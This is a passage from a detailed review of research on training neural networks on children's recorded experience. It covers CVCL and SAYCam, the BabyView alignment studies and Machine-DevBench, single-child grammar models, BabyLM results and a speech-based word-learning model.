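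The image network's features are probably not the main cause, because a linear probe trained on labelled pictures of this kind separated the 64 categories with 90.7% accuracy. CVCL lacks word vectors that fit objects outside the scenes where the words appeared in training. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern with newer networks trained on children's video.

Lake told Scientific American that current models could generalise meaningfully from less data than they now get. That is a fair reading of the results on child S's home frames, where CLIP's extra data gained it only five points over CVCL. On new pictures with white backgrounds, CLIP's lead was 65 points. This second test is more relevant to the data efficiency gap, because children must also apply a word outside the home where they learned it. CVCL closed little of the gap on that test.

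### All three children

A result from one child could be a quirk of that child's recordings. Until recently researchers could not check, because only some of child S's videos had transcripts. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe all the SAYCam videos. This gave 266,000 training utterances, about seven times as many as before. Whisper was poor at telling speakers apart, so they kept everything it transcribed, including the child's own speech, except phrases it had invented and repeated. They also replaced the convolutional image network with a vision transformer, trained separately on each child's video.

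Switching to automatic transcripts lowered the score only slightly. On the same videos and the same 22 categories as before, the new version scored 56.9%, against 61.6% with human transcripts. Vong and Lake attribute the small drop partly to how slowly a child's view changes, so that a timestamp a few seconds off usually still lands on the right scene. They then trained a model only on the videos of child S that had no part in the test, and it scored 57.1%. This suggests that the earlier result did not depend on near-copies of the test frames in the training set. The model was still not tested on a new home, since both sets of videos show the same rooms and many of the same objects.

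To compare the children, Vong and Lake built a harder test with 41 categories that appear in all three homes, including banana, sock, horse and pillow. They took the most concrete words from the CDI, used CLIP to find matching frames in the videos and then checked each frame by hand. This procedure favours clear views because frames that CLIP could not match to a word were left out before the hand check.

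| Child | Training utterances | Well-matched pairs | Score on own home, 41 categories | Score on new pictures, 60 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 122,571 | 9,320 (7.6%) | 51% | 36–37% |
| Y | 71,101 | 3,514 (4.9%) | 49% | 28% |
| A | 72,810 | 3,223 (4.4%) | 43% | 30% |

Every score is above the 25% that guessing would give. The models also did better than chance on the other children's homes, though less well than on the home of the child they were trained on. So the result is not limited to child S, though S's footage is the most favourable of the three. Some of S's lead over Y may come from the test itself, because S's test videos, unlike A's and Y's, partly overlapped with the training videos.

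Vong and Lake explain the differences by semantic alignment, which is how closely the words being spoken match what is in view. They used CLIP to rate every frame-utterance pair, and the third column of the table gives the number above a threshold. Child A's parents often talked to each other about things the camera did not show, while child S mostly played with one parent who talked about the game. The explanation is plausible, but three children are weak evidence for it. Child S had 2.7 times as many well-matched pairs as Y and scored only two points higher, whereas Y had 9% more than A and scored six points higher. On new pictures, A scored slightly higher than Y. The experiments by Frank and colleagues are stronger evidence, because accuracy fell sharply when they removed the well-matched pairs from a much larger collection. Similar training on footage from many children, covered in the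 next section, has given results close to chance.

### What more video from the same home adds

Vong and Lake also trained a model on all of child S's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as CVCL had. It scored 63.2% on the 22 categories, 1.6 points above the original CVCL. The fairer comparison is with the same kind of network trained on automatic transcripts of the smaller set, which scored 56.9%. The gain is then 6.3 points for about three times as many utterances, or roughly four points per doubling. Even this may overstate the benefit of more data, because the larger training set again includes the videos from which the test frames came. The model trained only on other videos had more than twice as many utterances as the smaller set and did no better.

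One possible reason is that the test has little room left, as CLIP itself reaches only 66.7%. But the new pictures leave plenty of room, and the gain there was small too, from 34.7% for the original CVCL to 36–37%. (The comparison is rough, since the image network and the number of categories also changed.)

Vong and Lake suggest another reason: the extra videos show more of the same scenes and the same kind of talk. This fits their own results but conflicts with BabyView, in which Frank and colleagues found that a model trained on footage from one or a few children did about as well as one trained on an equal amount of footage from many. If variety matters so little, the sameness of child S's home is unlikely to be the main limit. Frank and colleagues also found that accuracy rose much faster with data when the image network had been trained on internet pictures. This again suggests that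 the limit is the image network, which in CVCL was trained only on the same child's video.

CVCL learned a few dozen words from 1% of a childhood, but the only measurement of extra footage from the same child found a small return. At least for this learning method, that result doesn't support the inference that the other 99% would supply the rest of a child's vocabulary.

### Objections and replies

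CVCL received language as typed words. A transcript marks where each word starts and stops, which an infant has to work out from continuous sound. It also drops intonation and emphasis, which may help infants find those boundaries. Vong and colleagues acknowledge both points, and Vong and Lake propose learning from raw speech as a next step. Automatic transcription does not remove the objection, because Whisper learned to recognise words from far more speech than any child hears, so it solves a hard part of the child's problem using outside data.

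Nearly all the tested words are names of common, concrete things. Vong and Lake say such nouns are frequent in the recordings and easy to test. Verbs are harder to work with because parents often describe what the child is doing, so "run" and "jump" mostly occur with frames blurred by movement. CVCL processes one still frame at a time, so it would probably learn verbs badly anyway. Testing mainly nouns is reasonable for a model of how word learning starts, because nouns make up a large part of early vocabularies in most languages. Still, children's first words also include "no" and "uh oh", which do not name anything a camera could record. Many researchers who accept cross-situational learning for nouns think children need more to learn verbs, such as clues from sentence structure.

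CVCL's vocabulary is also small. The model did better than chance on at most 80 words across its two tests, and was wrong more often than right on many of those. A two-year-old understands several hundred. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which had about 1% of the child's experience and was tested only on words for which Vong and colleagues had pictures. But these limits do not show that the method would reach a child's vocabulary with more data, and the results on extra footage suggest that it would get there slowly, if at all.

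Children also get help from following a speaker's gaze, pointing, picking things up and asking for them, none of which CVCL can do. Vong and colleagues argue that the video contains some of this help indirectly, because the child chose where to look and the adults responded to what the child was doing. But CVCL gives the same weight to "Daddy's home soon" as to "there's the cat". A toddler who notices what a parent is looking at could in principle treat the second as naming something and ignore the first. Frank and colleagues judged that only about a tenth of BabyView frames show something the accompanying words refer to, so being able to pick out those moments would help a great deal.

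*Objects Before Words* (2026) describes BabyMind, a model with an inductive bias towards objects, which CVCL lacks. BabyMind first marks out regions of the frame that are likely to be objects and follows them for a short time around each utterance. It then matches the words to that set of objects, whereas CVCL matches them to the whole frame. BabyMind scored 2.6 points higher than CVCL on the 15 categories that do not overlap, so the bias helps, but by this measure only a little. This agrees with the view of Vong and colleagues that such biases may improve learning without being essential to getting started.

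Bowers objects to more than the repeated passes. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), he argues that networks and children learn under such different conditions that results like CVCL's justify no conclusion about innate linguistic knowledge. Vong and colleagues claim only that one child's recordings hold enough information for a generic learner to acquire some word meanings, and a difference in training conditions does not refute that. The difference does count against using CVCL as evidence about how children learn, and the 400 shuffled passes are the clearest mismatch.

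Jiang and colleagues, whose single-pass system for child S's video also learned from speech, measured how much repeated passes over the data contribute to the four-picture score. In their tests, CVCL scored 57.3% on child S's frames with the usual 400 passes, but 27.5%, barely above chance, with one pass in chronological order and no replay. Adding replay, so that the model was trained on each item about six times, raised the score to 36.4%. Their full system, which also learned from the stretches of video without speech, reached 43.4%. Compared with that system, roughly two-fifths of CVCL's margin over chance therefore depended on training conditions that no child has.

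## Why the same training fails on footage from many children

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues applied CVCL's basic method to BabyView, which has 863 hours of video from 31 families, about 14 times as much as CVCL had. The models did barely better than guessing on a test of word meanings and simple grammar, while the same kinds of model did much better when trained on captioned photographs. Lin and colleagues concluded that current methods fail on children's footage because the words around a child seldom match what is in view. Later evidence supports part of this conclusion, but it indicates that the image network causes much of the failure. It also suggests that CVCL and the BabyView models differ less than their headline scores imply.

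### Measuring how well words match pictures

To compare semantic alignment across datasets, Lin and colleagues ran utterances and the frames recorded with them through CLIP and noted the cosine similarity of each pair. They then shuffled the utterances, so that each frame got one from a different clip, and computed the similarities again. If the words describe the pictures, the true pairs should have clearly higher similarities than the shuffled ones. The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

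A = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

Here P is the distribution of similarities for true pairs, Q is the distribution for shuffled pairs, and KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over draws from P. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a pair is equally likely to be true or shuffled, learning only its similarity reduces your uncertainty about which it is by a fraction equal to the score, on average.

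| Dataset | Content | Alignment, scored with CLIP | Alignment, scored with Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Ego4D | Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| HowTo | Instructional videos | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| COCO-MC | Photographs with written captions | 0.916 | 0.969 |

By this measure, CLIP can hardly distinguish real pairings of words and pictures in a child's day from random ones, whereas it almost always can for captioned photographs. The second column of scores comes from a newer Meta model that can process whole clips. It ranks the two head-camera collections in the opposite order, so the small difference between them means little. Three other scoring methods gave broadly similar results. Lin and colleagues also shuffled 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the photographs' captions, and the score fell steadily, as it should.

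But a dataset can score near zero even when some of its pairs match well. If a tenth of the pairs scored higher than every shuffled pair and the rest looked just like shuffled pairs, the alignment score would be only about 0.05. The BabyView figures are therefore compatible with a useful minority of well-matched pairs, which other studies have tried to count.

### How often infants hear about what they see

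Alvin Tan, Jane Yang and colleagues made such a count in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, for 19 BabyView children aged 5 to 36 months. They scored each utterance by its highest CLIP similarity to any frame recorded during it, and called the utterance highly aligned if the score exceeded 0.24.

To check whether CLIP's similarity scores agreed with human judgment, the researchers had 80 adults match utterances with video frames. Each adult saw an utterance and four frames, or a frame and four utterances, and picked the match. People chose correctly more often when the CLIP similarity was higher, and they were right half the time at a similarity of about 0.25, close to the threshold.

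On average, 12.64% of utterances were highly aligned with the scene. The figure was near 16% in some families and near 8% in others, and it was below 20% in nearly every age group. Much of the remaining speech was between adults or about absent things, such as "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows". Alignment was higher for adults' speech than for children's, for long utterances than for short ones, and for utterances with concrete or common words. The researchers expected alignment to fall as children grew and conversation became more abstract, but they found a slight decline only for the longest utterances.

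The method gave "Should I get you a fork?" a fairly high score in a kitchen with no fork in sight. It can also miss real matches, because CLIP crops each frame to its centre and may cut out an object at the edge, and because a parent may name a toy a few seconds before the child turns to it.

Frank and colleagues reached a similar figure another way. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how strongly each utterance in a newer BabyView release referred to something visible. About 10% passed, and 7% contained the object's name. Most of the other passing utterances referred to it with phrases like "look at that!". After comparing Gemini's ratings with human judgments of 1,500 frames, they estimated the true rate at about 16%. Letting their word-learning models choose the best frame from within five seconds of an utterance helped only a little, mainly in models with internet-trained image networks.

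Speech and video seem slightly better aligned in child S's footage than in BabyView. In the videos that Vong and Lake set aside to monitor training, 13.5% of S's utterances passed the same CLIP threshold. They checked only one random frame per utterance, which lowers the count, so the true gap may be wider. Better alignment may partly explain CVCL's success.

### A test built from the training vocabulary

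DevBench, an existing test for comparing such models with children, suits small models badly. Its main looking test has 75 trials covering 28 words. In its picture-vocabulary test, 21% of the words never occur in BabyView, so failing on them may show nothing about how a model learns.

Lin and colleagues therefore built Machine-DevBench from the training text. Their software groups words by how often they occur, in bands from one occurrence to more than 512, and keeps the concrete words that can be drawn. A language model writes short captions for each word and for a contrasting one, and an image generator illustrates both, once as a photograph and once as a cartoon. Other models then discard trials in which the pictures do not fit the captions. For the published comparison, Lin and colleagues used only words found in all four datasets.

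The test has more than 3,700 trials in ten tasks. In each trial, the model has to pick which of two pictures matches the words, so guessing scores 50%. The noun task has 1,792 trials, and its two options always come from the same category, such as dog and cat or fork and spoon. A second task tests adjectives, and eight test grammar with pairs like "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". The overall score is the average of a word score and a grammar score.

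Because the pipeline is automatic, the test depends on what today's image generators can draw and what today's vision models can recognise. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they show that scores on Machine-DevBench rise and fall with scores on DevBench across their 16 trained models.

### What the models scored

Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each dataset. The contrastive model, CLIP+, learns as CVCL does but has a larger language network, and its contrastive training alternates with steps that train the image and language networks separately. The generative model, based on a design called LLaVA, learns to produce, one at a time, the words that go with a picture. Both models' image and language networks started from scratch and trained only on the dataset in question. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every model about four million images,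 1.12 million words, and between 407,000 and 483,000 matched image-text pairs.

| Training data | Contrastive, overall (%) | Generative, overall (%) | Contrastive, nouns only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Ego4D | 50.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| HowTo | 56.1 | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| COCO-MC | 66.5 | 61.9 | 77.5 |
| Off-the-shelf CLIP (400 million web pairs) | 78.8 | – | 94.6 |

The contrastive model trained on curated captions covered a little over half the distance from guessing to off-the-shelf CLIP, and the generative one about two-fifths, so Lin and colleagues are generous in describing these models as approaching CLIP. Still, the models used about one eight-hundredth of CLIP's picture–caption pairs, and BabyView models trained on as many pairs as they were showed almost no learning on the test.

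The shuffled-caption experiment was meant to show that alignment causes the difference. The contrastive model scored 66.5% with every caption in place, 65.9% with a quarter of them shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three-quarters and 48.8% with all of them shuffled. So alignment matters, and a model with no true pairs learns nothing. But the decline is surprisingly gentle, since the model kept about two-thirds of its margin over chance with only a quarter of its captions correct.

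Alignment alone does not easily explain this result. By the arithmetic used above, a dataset with three-quarters of its captions shuffled can score at most about 0.14 for alignment, less than the instructional videos' 0.193. Yet the contrastive model trained on the partly shuffled captions got 61.2%, while the one trained on instructional videos got 56.1%, so something else about the photographs must help.

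The most likely explanation is the image network. Each model's image network was trained on that model's own dataset, and shuffling the captions doesn't affect that training. In a linear probe on ImageNet, the network trained on COCO-MC's images scored 71.9%, the one trained on instructional videos scored 56.0%, and the one trained on BabyView scored 52.9%. The four datasets therefore differed in the quality of the image networks they produced, as well as in how well their words matched the images.

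Frank and colleagues separated the two by keeping the BabyView words and changing only the image network. Internet-trained networks did much better than child-trained ones. They also led on a test with 82 kinds of object in frames from other BabyView homes, where child-trained networks should have had the advantage. The same study isolated the effect of alignment by training on only the tenth of pairs that Gemini judged aligned, which raised the best model's score on photographs from 81.6% to 88.8%. Including the other nine-tenths therefore hurt performance, at least for a model whose image network was already good.

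### Reconciling the failure with CVCL

CVCL picked the right frame 61.6% of the time on a four-way test where chance is 25%. Several differences between the studies could explain why BabyView models did much worse, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The most informative evidence is in an appendix, where Lin and colleagues ran CVCL itself on DevBench's pictures, which come from nobody's home.

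| Model | Two pictures (chance 50%) | Four pictures (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL (child S, 61 hours) | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Contrastive, BabyView | 57.0 | 30.0 |
| Contrastive, COCO-MC | 96.1 | 62.2 |
| Off-the-shelf CLIP | 98.7 | 95.8 |

The successful model and the failed one do about equally badly on these pictures. CVCL's average across these pictures and two grammar tests is 34.7%, below the 37.5% expected from guessing. The grammar tests are a poor measure of CVCL, though, because it averages word vectors and so cannot understand word order. Much of the conflict comes from where the test pictures were taken, because CVCL's high score is for frames from the home it trained in. Lin and colleagues ran no comparable test for BabyView.

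The choice of wrong answers probably matters too. CVCL's test drew them at random from other categories, so a model might have to tell a ball from a kitchen, a staircase and some sand, while in Machine-DevBench it has to tell a dog from a cat. Word frequency explains less. CVCL's 22 categories are among the most common things in child S's recordings, and Machine-DevBench includes words that occur only once, but the gap between the BabyView models and the better-trained ones was widest on common nouns.

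Hand-made transcripts explain little of the difference in results, since Vong and Lake's scores fell by less than five points when they replaced them with automatic ones for the same videos. BabyView's automatic transcripts may be worse, but no study has compared a model trained on them with one trained on human transcripts of the same recordings.

Frank and colleagues' finding that the number of children hardly matters held for 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 training pairs. That counts against the idea that mixing footage from different families makes learning harder. However, they ran this control only with their largest internet-trained image network, which had already learned visual features before it was trained on any child's footage. A network that must learn those features from the same footage might benefit from a thousand views of the same cup in one kitchen, or it might need views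 of many kitchens. In vision-only training, child S's video did about as well as video from some 50 adults, which hints that the number of homes would have only a small effect.

No published experiment separates all these explanations, but the recordings needed for such an experiment now exist. The newest BabyView release includes a child with 192 hours of video, three times what CVCL had. An experimenter could use CVCL's training procedure on that child's footage alone, and again on an equal number of pairs drawn from all the families, training each model's image network on the same footage as the rest of the model. The experimenter would then test both models on the same nouns in held-out frames from the child's own home, in frames from other homes and in outside pictures, once with random alternatives and once with similar ones. If the single-child model scored near 60% on frames from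 the child's own home and near chance on the outside pictures, that would explain the conflict. If it also failed on frames from the child's own home, the explanation would be something in child S's recordings, perhaps the long stretches of play with one talkative parent.

### The public challenge

Lin and colleagues built a competition around their negative result. Entrants may train only on BabyView's 2025.1 release, and may not use any other images, video, text or audio, even to set a network's starting weights. Frank and colleagues' best model would not qualify, because its image network was trained on internet pictures. Meta's *What a submission is* requires entrants to repeat each training run at least three times with different random seeds and report the average and the spread.

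Entries are judged on Machine-DevBench and on separate sets of vision and language tests. The vision and language tests are included because joint training on pictures and words often damages the networks it combines. In the BabyView runs, it lowered the image network's ImageNet score from 52.9% to 47.5% for the contrastive model and to 29.0% for the generative one. An entry loses credit if its networks end up worse than the same networks trained on pictures or text alone.

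The organisers would call the challenge a success if BabyView-only entries closed "a meaningful fraction" of the Machine-DevBench gap to web-scale models without this damage, and would take that as evidence that the main bottleneck is algorithmic and not a shortage of data. They do not say what fraction would be meaningful. The gap between the contrastive baseline and off-the-shelf CLIP is about 25 points. A natural milestone is 66.5%, the score of the same baseline trained on curated captions, which Meta's *Leaderboard* lists as the "topline". A BabyView-only entry that reached this score would have made up for messy data through its method alone.

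There are already signs that the method matters. The generative model has to predict every word a parent says, including many that can't be predicted from the picture, and nothing in its training objective links a particular word to a particular thing. Pal and Banerjee (2026), in *GAVAGAI*, added such a link to a captioning model trained on SAYCam. Their method assigns the content words for each scene to regions of the picture, and a word that names nothing visible can go to a "nothing" slot. Word-to-picture accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.7%. A contrastive model trained on the same child still did better on its own benchmark, so the change mostly repaired a poor objective.

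Finding the aligned moments without help is harder. The gain from training on aligned pairs alone depended on Gemini, which had learned from far more data than any child gets, and the rules exclude it. An entrant would need a model that works out for itself which utterances match the video, perhaps by starting with a few words it has learned reliably and using them to judge the rest. If nobody manages this, it would be unclear whether the footage lacks what a learner needs or the right algorithm has not been found.

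## Learning grammar from one child's transcripts

A child who knows what "toy" means still has to learn that "I saw this toy" is grammatical and "I saw this toys" is not. Much of grammar shows in the order and form of words alone, so researchers can study it by training a language model on transcripts without video. This avoids the poor match between the speech and what the child was seeing, which held back the models that learned word meanings. Wang, Vong and colleagues trained language models on 225,000 words of speech from child S's recordings (*Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, 2023), the same amount that CVCL used.

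### How nouns and verbs separate

The researchers left out the child's own speech and replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with a placeholder, which left a vocabulary of 2,350. They trained two general-purpose networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes a sentence from left to right, keeps a running summary and predicts the next word. A CBOW (continuous bag of words) network predicts a missing word from its neighbours, and it worked best with one neighbour on each side. Both networks represent each word as 512 numbers, which start out random.

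The model learns classes such as nouns and verbs without labels, because words that occur in similar places lead to similar predictions. "Ball" and "cup" both follow "the" and "your", so training moves the numbers that represent them closer together and away from those for "put" and "want". When Wang and colleagues plotted the numbers for common words, nouns and verbs formed two large groups, and the verbs split into those that take an object and those that do not. Nouns also grouped by meaning, such as animals, clothing and body parts. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" ended up close together because a parent had read the child a picture book about a farm.

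A cluster in a plot doesn't show that a network uses the distinction between nouns and verbs, so the researchers also removed a noun or verb from sentences the networks had not trained on, and calculated how probable each noun and verb in the vocabulary was in the gap. For "we might go to the ___ today", the LSTM's top guesses were "library" (61%), "playground" (10%) and the correct word, "beach" (9%). Over 2,412 gaps, the LSTM favoured the right word class 98% of the time and CBOW 91%, compared with 65% for always answering "verb". CBOW's result means that one word on either side is usually enough to tell a noun from a verb in this speech, a simple clue that a child could also use.

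A third network also received a video frame with each sentence. It predicted words slightly better, especially nouns and verbs, but its word representations were much like those of the text-only LSTM.

### A minimal pair, worked through

A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. To test a model on "I saw this toy" and "I saw this toys", researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each. For a model that predicts the next word, this is a product:

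P(I saw this toy) = P(I) × P(saw | I) × P(this | I saw) × P(toy | I saw this)

"I saw this toy" and "I saw this toys" share their first three words, so only the probability of the last word differs. If the model gives "toy" a probability of 0.008 after "I saw this" and "toys" 0.003 (invented figures), it gets the pair right. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing gives 50%.

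A model could pass this pair without learning anything about "this", because "toy" is more common than "toys". It would then wrongly choose "these toy" over "these toys". A high score is therefore good evidence of grammar only if such shortcuts do not work on the test.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs built from words that children commonly hear. The LSTM scored 67.7% on agreement between nouns and words like "this", and CBOW scored 61.1%. On agreement between subject and verb, the LSTM scored 55.7%, not much better than guessing.

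### Three children, six networks

These results came from one child, and the limited vocabulary left only 15 of Zorro's 23 tests usable. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) rebuilt all 23 tests with 2,000 pairs each, using only words that occur in all their training texts. They added two children, Sarah and Ellie, from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. For comparison, they also trained models on a similar amount of Wikipedia text and on the whole North American part of CHILDES.

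They trained six networks on each text, a small and a large version of each of three designs. The designs were the LSTM, a transformer modelled on GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model, which predicts the next word), and BabyBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words.

| Training text | Words and punctuation marks | Score on Zorro, range over six networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
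| Child S, 6 to 25 months | 212,000 | 65–70% | 67% |
| Sarah, 2 to 5 years | 221,000 | 66–70% | 69% |
| Ellie, 9 months to 5 years | 240,000 | 64–66% | 66% |
| Wikipedia | 261,000 | 57–62% | 60% |
| CHILDES, many children | 8.2 million | 78–88% | 83% |

The three children's results are close, so the finding for child S is not specific to one home. With one child's transcripts, the choice of network hardly mattered, and larger versions were no better overall. The choice mattered more with CHILDES, where the GPT-2-style networks scored 86–88% and the LSTMs 78–81%. CHILDES has about 37 times as much text as the average child's transcripts, and the average score was 16 percentage points higher, or roughly three points per doubling. Part of that gain may come from CHILDES covering more homes and ages.

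In all the single-child models, nouns and verbs separated as before, and accuracy on the gap test was between 94% and 98%. The models best learned "there is" with words of quantity, the choice between "she" and "her", and verbs like "give" with a missing subject. They failed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, especially when a relative clause came between the subject and the verb. In "the book that the girls like is here", the verb "is" must agree with "book", although "girls" is nearer.

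Wang and colleagues suggest that child S's recordings may stop too early. The transcripts end at 25 months, and English-speaking children start to produce these verb endings reliably between the ages of about two and four. But models trained on Sarah's and Ellie's transcripts, which run to age five, also failed. The problem is more likely that the transcripts contain too few words than that they end too early.

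In Qin and colleagues' study, models trained on child-directed speech scored six to nine points higher than those trained on Wikipedia, but parents' speech may not be better for learning grammar in general. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested two kinds of model in English, French and German on three sets of minimal pairs and found no consistent advantage for child-directed speech. Qin and colleagues' result may depend on the tiny amount of training text or on the test's everyday words, which are rarer in Wikipedia.

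### What more words and better methods add

A child hears far more than 225,000 words. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from amounts closer to what a child hears growing up. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the competition's aim as closing the data efficiency gap between human and computational learners. Entrants train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. By Frank's upper estimate, a child in a talkative home hears 10 million words in a little under a year and 100 million in more than eight years.

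The words do not come from one child's experience, though. The organisers' 100-million-word collection has 29 million words from CHILDES, and the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles and simple-English Wikipedia articles. Entrants may use other text. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, calculate that only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was child-directed.

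The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 minimal pairs that are harder on the whole than Zorro's. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 80% after training on 10 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which trains on predicting the next word and filling in hidden words at the same time, scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answer nearly 90% of the time, and a group's pooled judgment agrees with it 96% of the time.

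In the 2025 round, the organisers also limited repeated passes through the training data, because entries with more passes had done better the year before and dozens of repetitions are implausible for a child. Models could process at most 100 million words in total in the 10-million-word track and a billion in the larger track. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) compared the entries with GPT-2 and the previous winner, both trained under the new limit. The table shows average scores on the language tests.

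| Model, 2025 round | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in the standard way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

Replacing GPT-2 with GPT-BERT added about eight points, more than the six or so that either baseline gained from ten times as much text, although a more carefully tuned GPT-2 would probably narrow the difference. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which won the smaller track, adjusts which words it hides during training according to how hard they are to predict. Simple Diffusion, which won the larger track, combines hidden-word training with a method from image generators. It scored below GPT-BERT.

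Separate prizes went to the models that best matched human behaviour, such as reading times and the order in which children learn words. MoEP, which splits its work among several specialised sub-networks, won the smaller track, and CLASS-IT, which adds training on following instructions, won the larger one. A new track allowed a small model to learn from a larger one's feedback. BLM won it by writing story endings that a Llama model graded. The Llama model had learned from web-scale text, so this result is weaker evidence of what limited data can teach.

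The most popular idea in 2025, as in earlier rounds, was to present text from simple to complex, as a child encounters it. This has not helped consistently. The changes that have worked were to the network's design or its training task, and few were modelled on children.

The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an entry from Zhejiang University led the public 10-million-word leaderboard on 8 September with 42.25, an average over nine tests. The best entry from any other team scored 41.80, and the official GPT-2 baseline scored 37.38 on a July leaderboard quoted in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026). Leaderboard positions do not decide the workshop's awards. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the leading model and ran the experiments. It added compact restatements to the original text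 and hid more of the nearby words that give an answer away, so that the model had to use information from further back.

The ten models that Yang and colleagues list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, below the 81% reached in 2024. The limit on passes through the training text is one likely reason, since the 2024 winner had no such limit, but the two rounds also differ in training text and scoring. The ten models did much worse on a test of everyday physical knowledge, scoring 36% to 41% where guessing scores 37.5%. Training on more words helps only somewhat. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that held the 100-million-word track's highest score on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. It scored 59.5%, where guessing scores 50%.

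### How far this is from web-scale models

The gap between these models and models trained on trillions of words depends on the test. In 2025, some entries trained on 100 million words scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of reading and inference tasks that each model trains for separately, they fell short of both Llama and people. Charpentier and colleagues tried replacing that extra training with instructions and examples in the prompt, but gave up because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task that way.

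BLiMP covers common constructions, so equal scores on it do not mean that 100 million words are enough for all of grammar. Bazin and colleagues find much lower scores on rarer constructions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a collection of difficult minimal pairs, and similar models were barely above chance at forming questions, whether they had 10 million or 50 million words. Linguists use such constructions to argue that some grammar must be innate. Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens within 10 million words, and that models doing badly on a construction at that point do not improve significantly with more text.

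### Ready-made words and shallow statistics

Like CVCL, all these models received speech already divided into words, so they skipped a task every infant faces. The software that prepared child S's transcripts even split contractions, so the "'re" in "you're" counted as a separate word. The next section covers models that learn from sound instead. In a vocabulary of whole words, however, "toy" and "toys" are unrelated entries, so the network must learn separately for each noun which form is plural, whereas a child can hear the same ending on many nouns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, the first of which raises the models' scores while the second lowers them.

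A second objection is that a model can choose the right sentence from shallow statistics without learning the rule. The evidence from single-child models supports this objection more than their average scores suggest. Wang and colleagues also tested models that only count single words or adjacent pairs of words in the transcripts. These did well on words of quantity and on pronoun case, two of the three constructions that Qin and colleagues' networks learned best. A model that counts pairs can reject "the baby gave she my book", for example, because parents hardly ever say "gave she".

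The third construction also has a shortcut. One pair contrasts "give her the purple bear" with "the purple bear gave her". The Wikipedia-trained networks chose wrongly because no sentence in their training text began with "give". Parents often begin sentences that way, so a child-trained network could choose correctly by favouring a familiar first word. Agreement between "this" and its noun, where the score was a modest 67.7%, is harder to explain by a shortcut, because other words sometimes come between them and the LSTM did better than CBOW, which uses only the neighbouring words.

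The evidence that models trained on more text learn grammar rather than surface patterns is mixed. One test in the 2023 round measured whether a model generalises by a surface rule, such as whether "the" comes before "a", or by a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries, including the winner of the 10-million-word track, favoured surface rules, and the 100-million-word winner only weakly favoured grammatical ones. But *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models from the 2024 round had learned to distinguish constructions that look the same on the surface, which should not be possible from counts of neighbouring words. Models that were better at this also did better on BabyLM's tests. These models trained on at least 40 times as much text as any single-child model, so the finding does not show that the single-child models' scores reflect grammar.

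## Learning speech sounds and words from one home's recordings

Nearly all the models of word meaning and grammar described so far trained on text already divided into words. Raviv and colleagues, in a group led by the Princeton neuroscientist Uri Hasson, gave networks the infant's harder task of learning from continuous sound. They trained a separate network for each of eight children in the First 1,000 Days recordings. Each network started from random weights and learned only from the speech in that child's home, which ranged from 1,900 to 6,600 hours per child. Their preprint appeared in March 2026, and *Science* published the study in early November.

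The study's main result is that each model's vocabulary grew at almost the same pace as the child's. The researchers built much of that agreement into the training, so it is weak evidence about how children learn. The study gives better evidence of how much speech and repetition models like these need, which seems to be more than a child needs.

### From sound to units to words

The model has an encoder, a decoder and a dictionary. The encoder assigns one of 512 labels, called speech units, to every 20 milliseconds of audio. Nobody defines these units in advance. The encoder learns them with DinoSR, a method similar to the DINO method that Orhan and Lake used for images. One copy of the network, the teacher, sorts each slice of sound into one of 512 clusters. A second copy, the student, gets the same audio with 80% of it hidden and has to predict the teacher's labels. To do this, it must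 learn which sounds tend to occur together.

The decoder learns the order in which units occur. It first merges repeats, so a vowel that gets the same label for six slices in a row becomes one unit with a length of six. It then predicts each unit from the ones before it, much as GPT-2 predicts the next word. Many sounds could follow "do you want the", but once the first units of "ball" have occurred, a decoder trained on many examples of the word can predict the rest. The encoder and decoder train at the same time, but the decoder's errors do not change the encoder, so learning words does not change the sound units.

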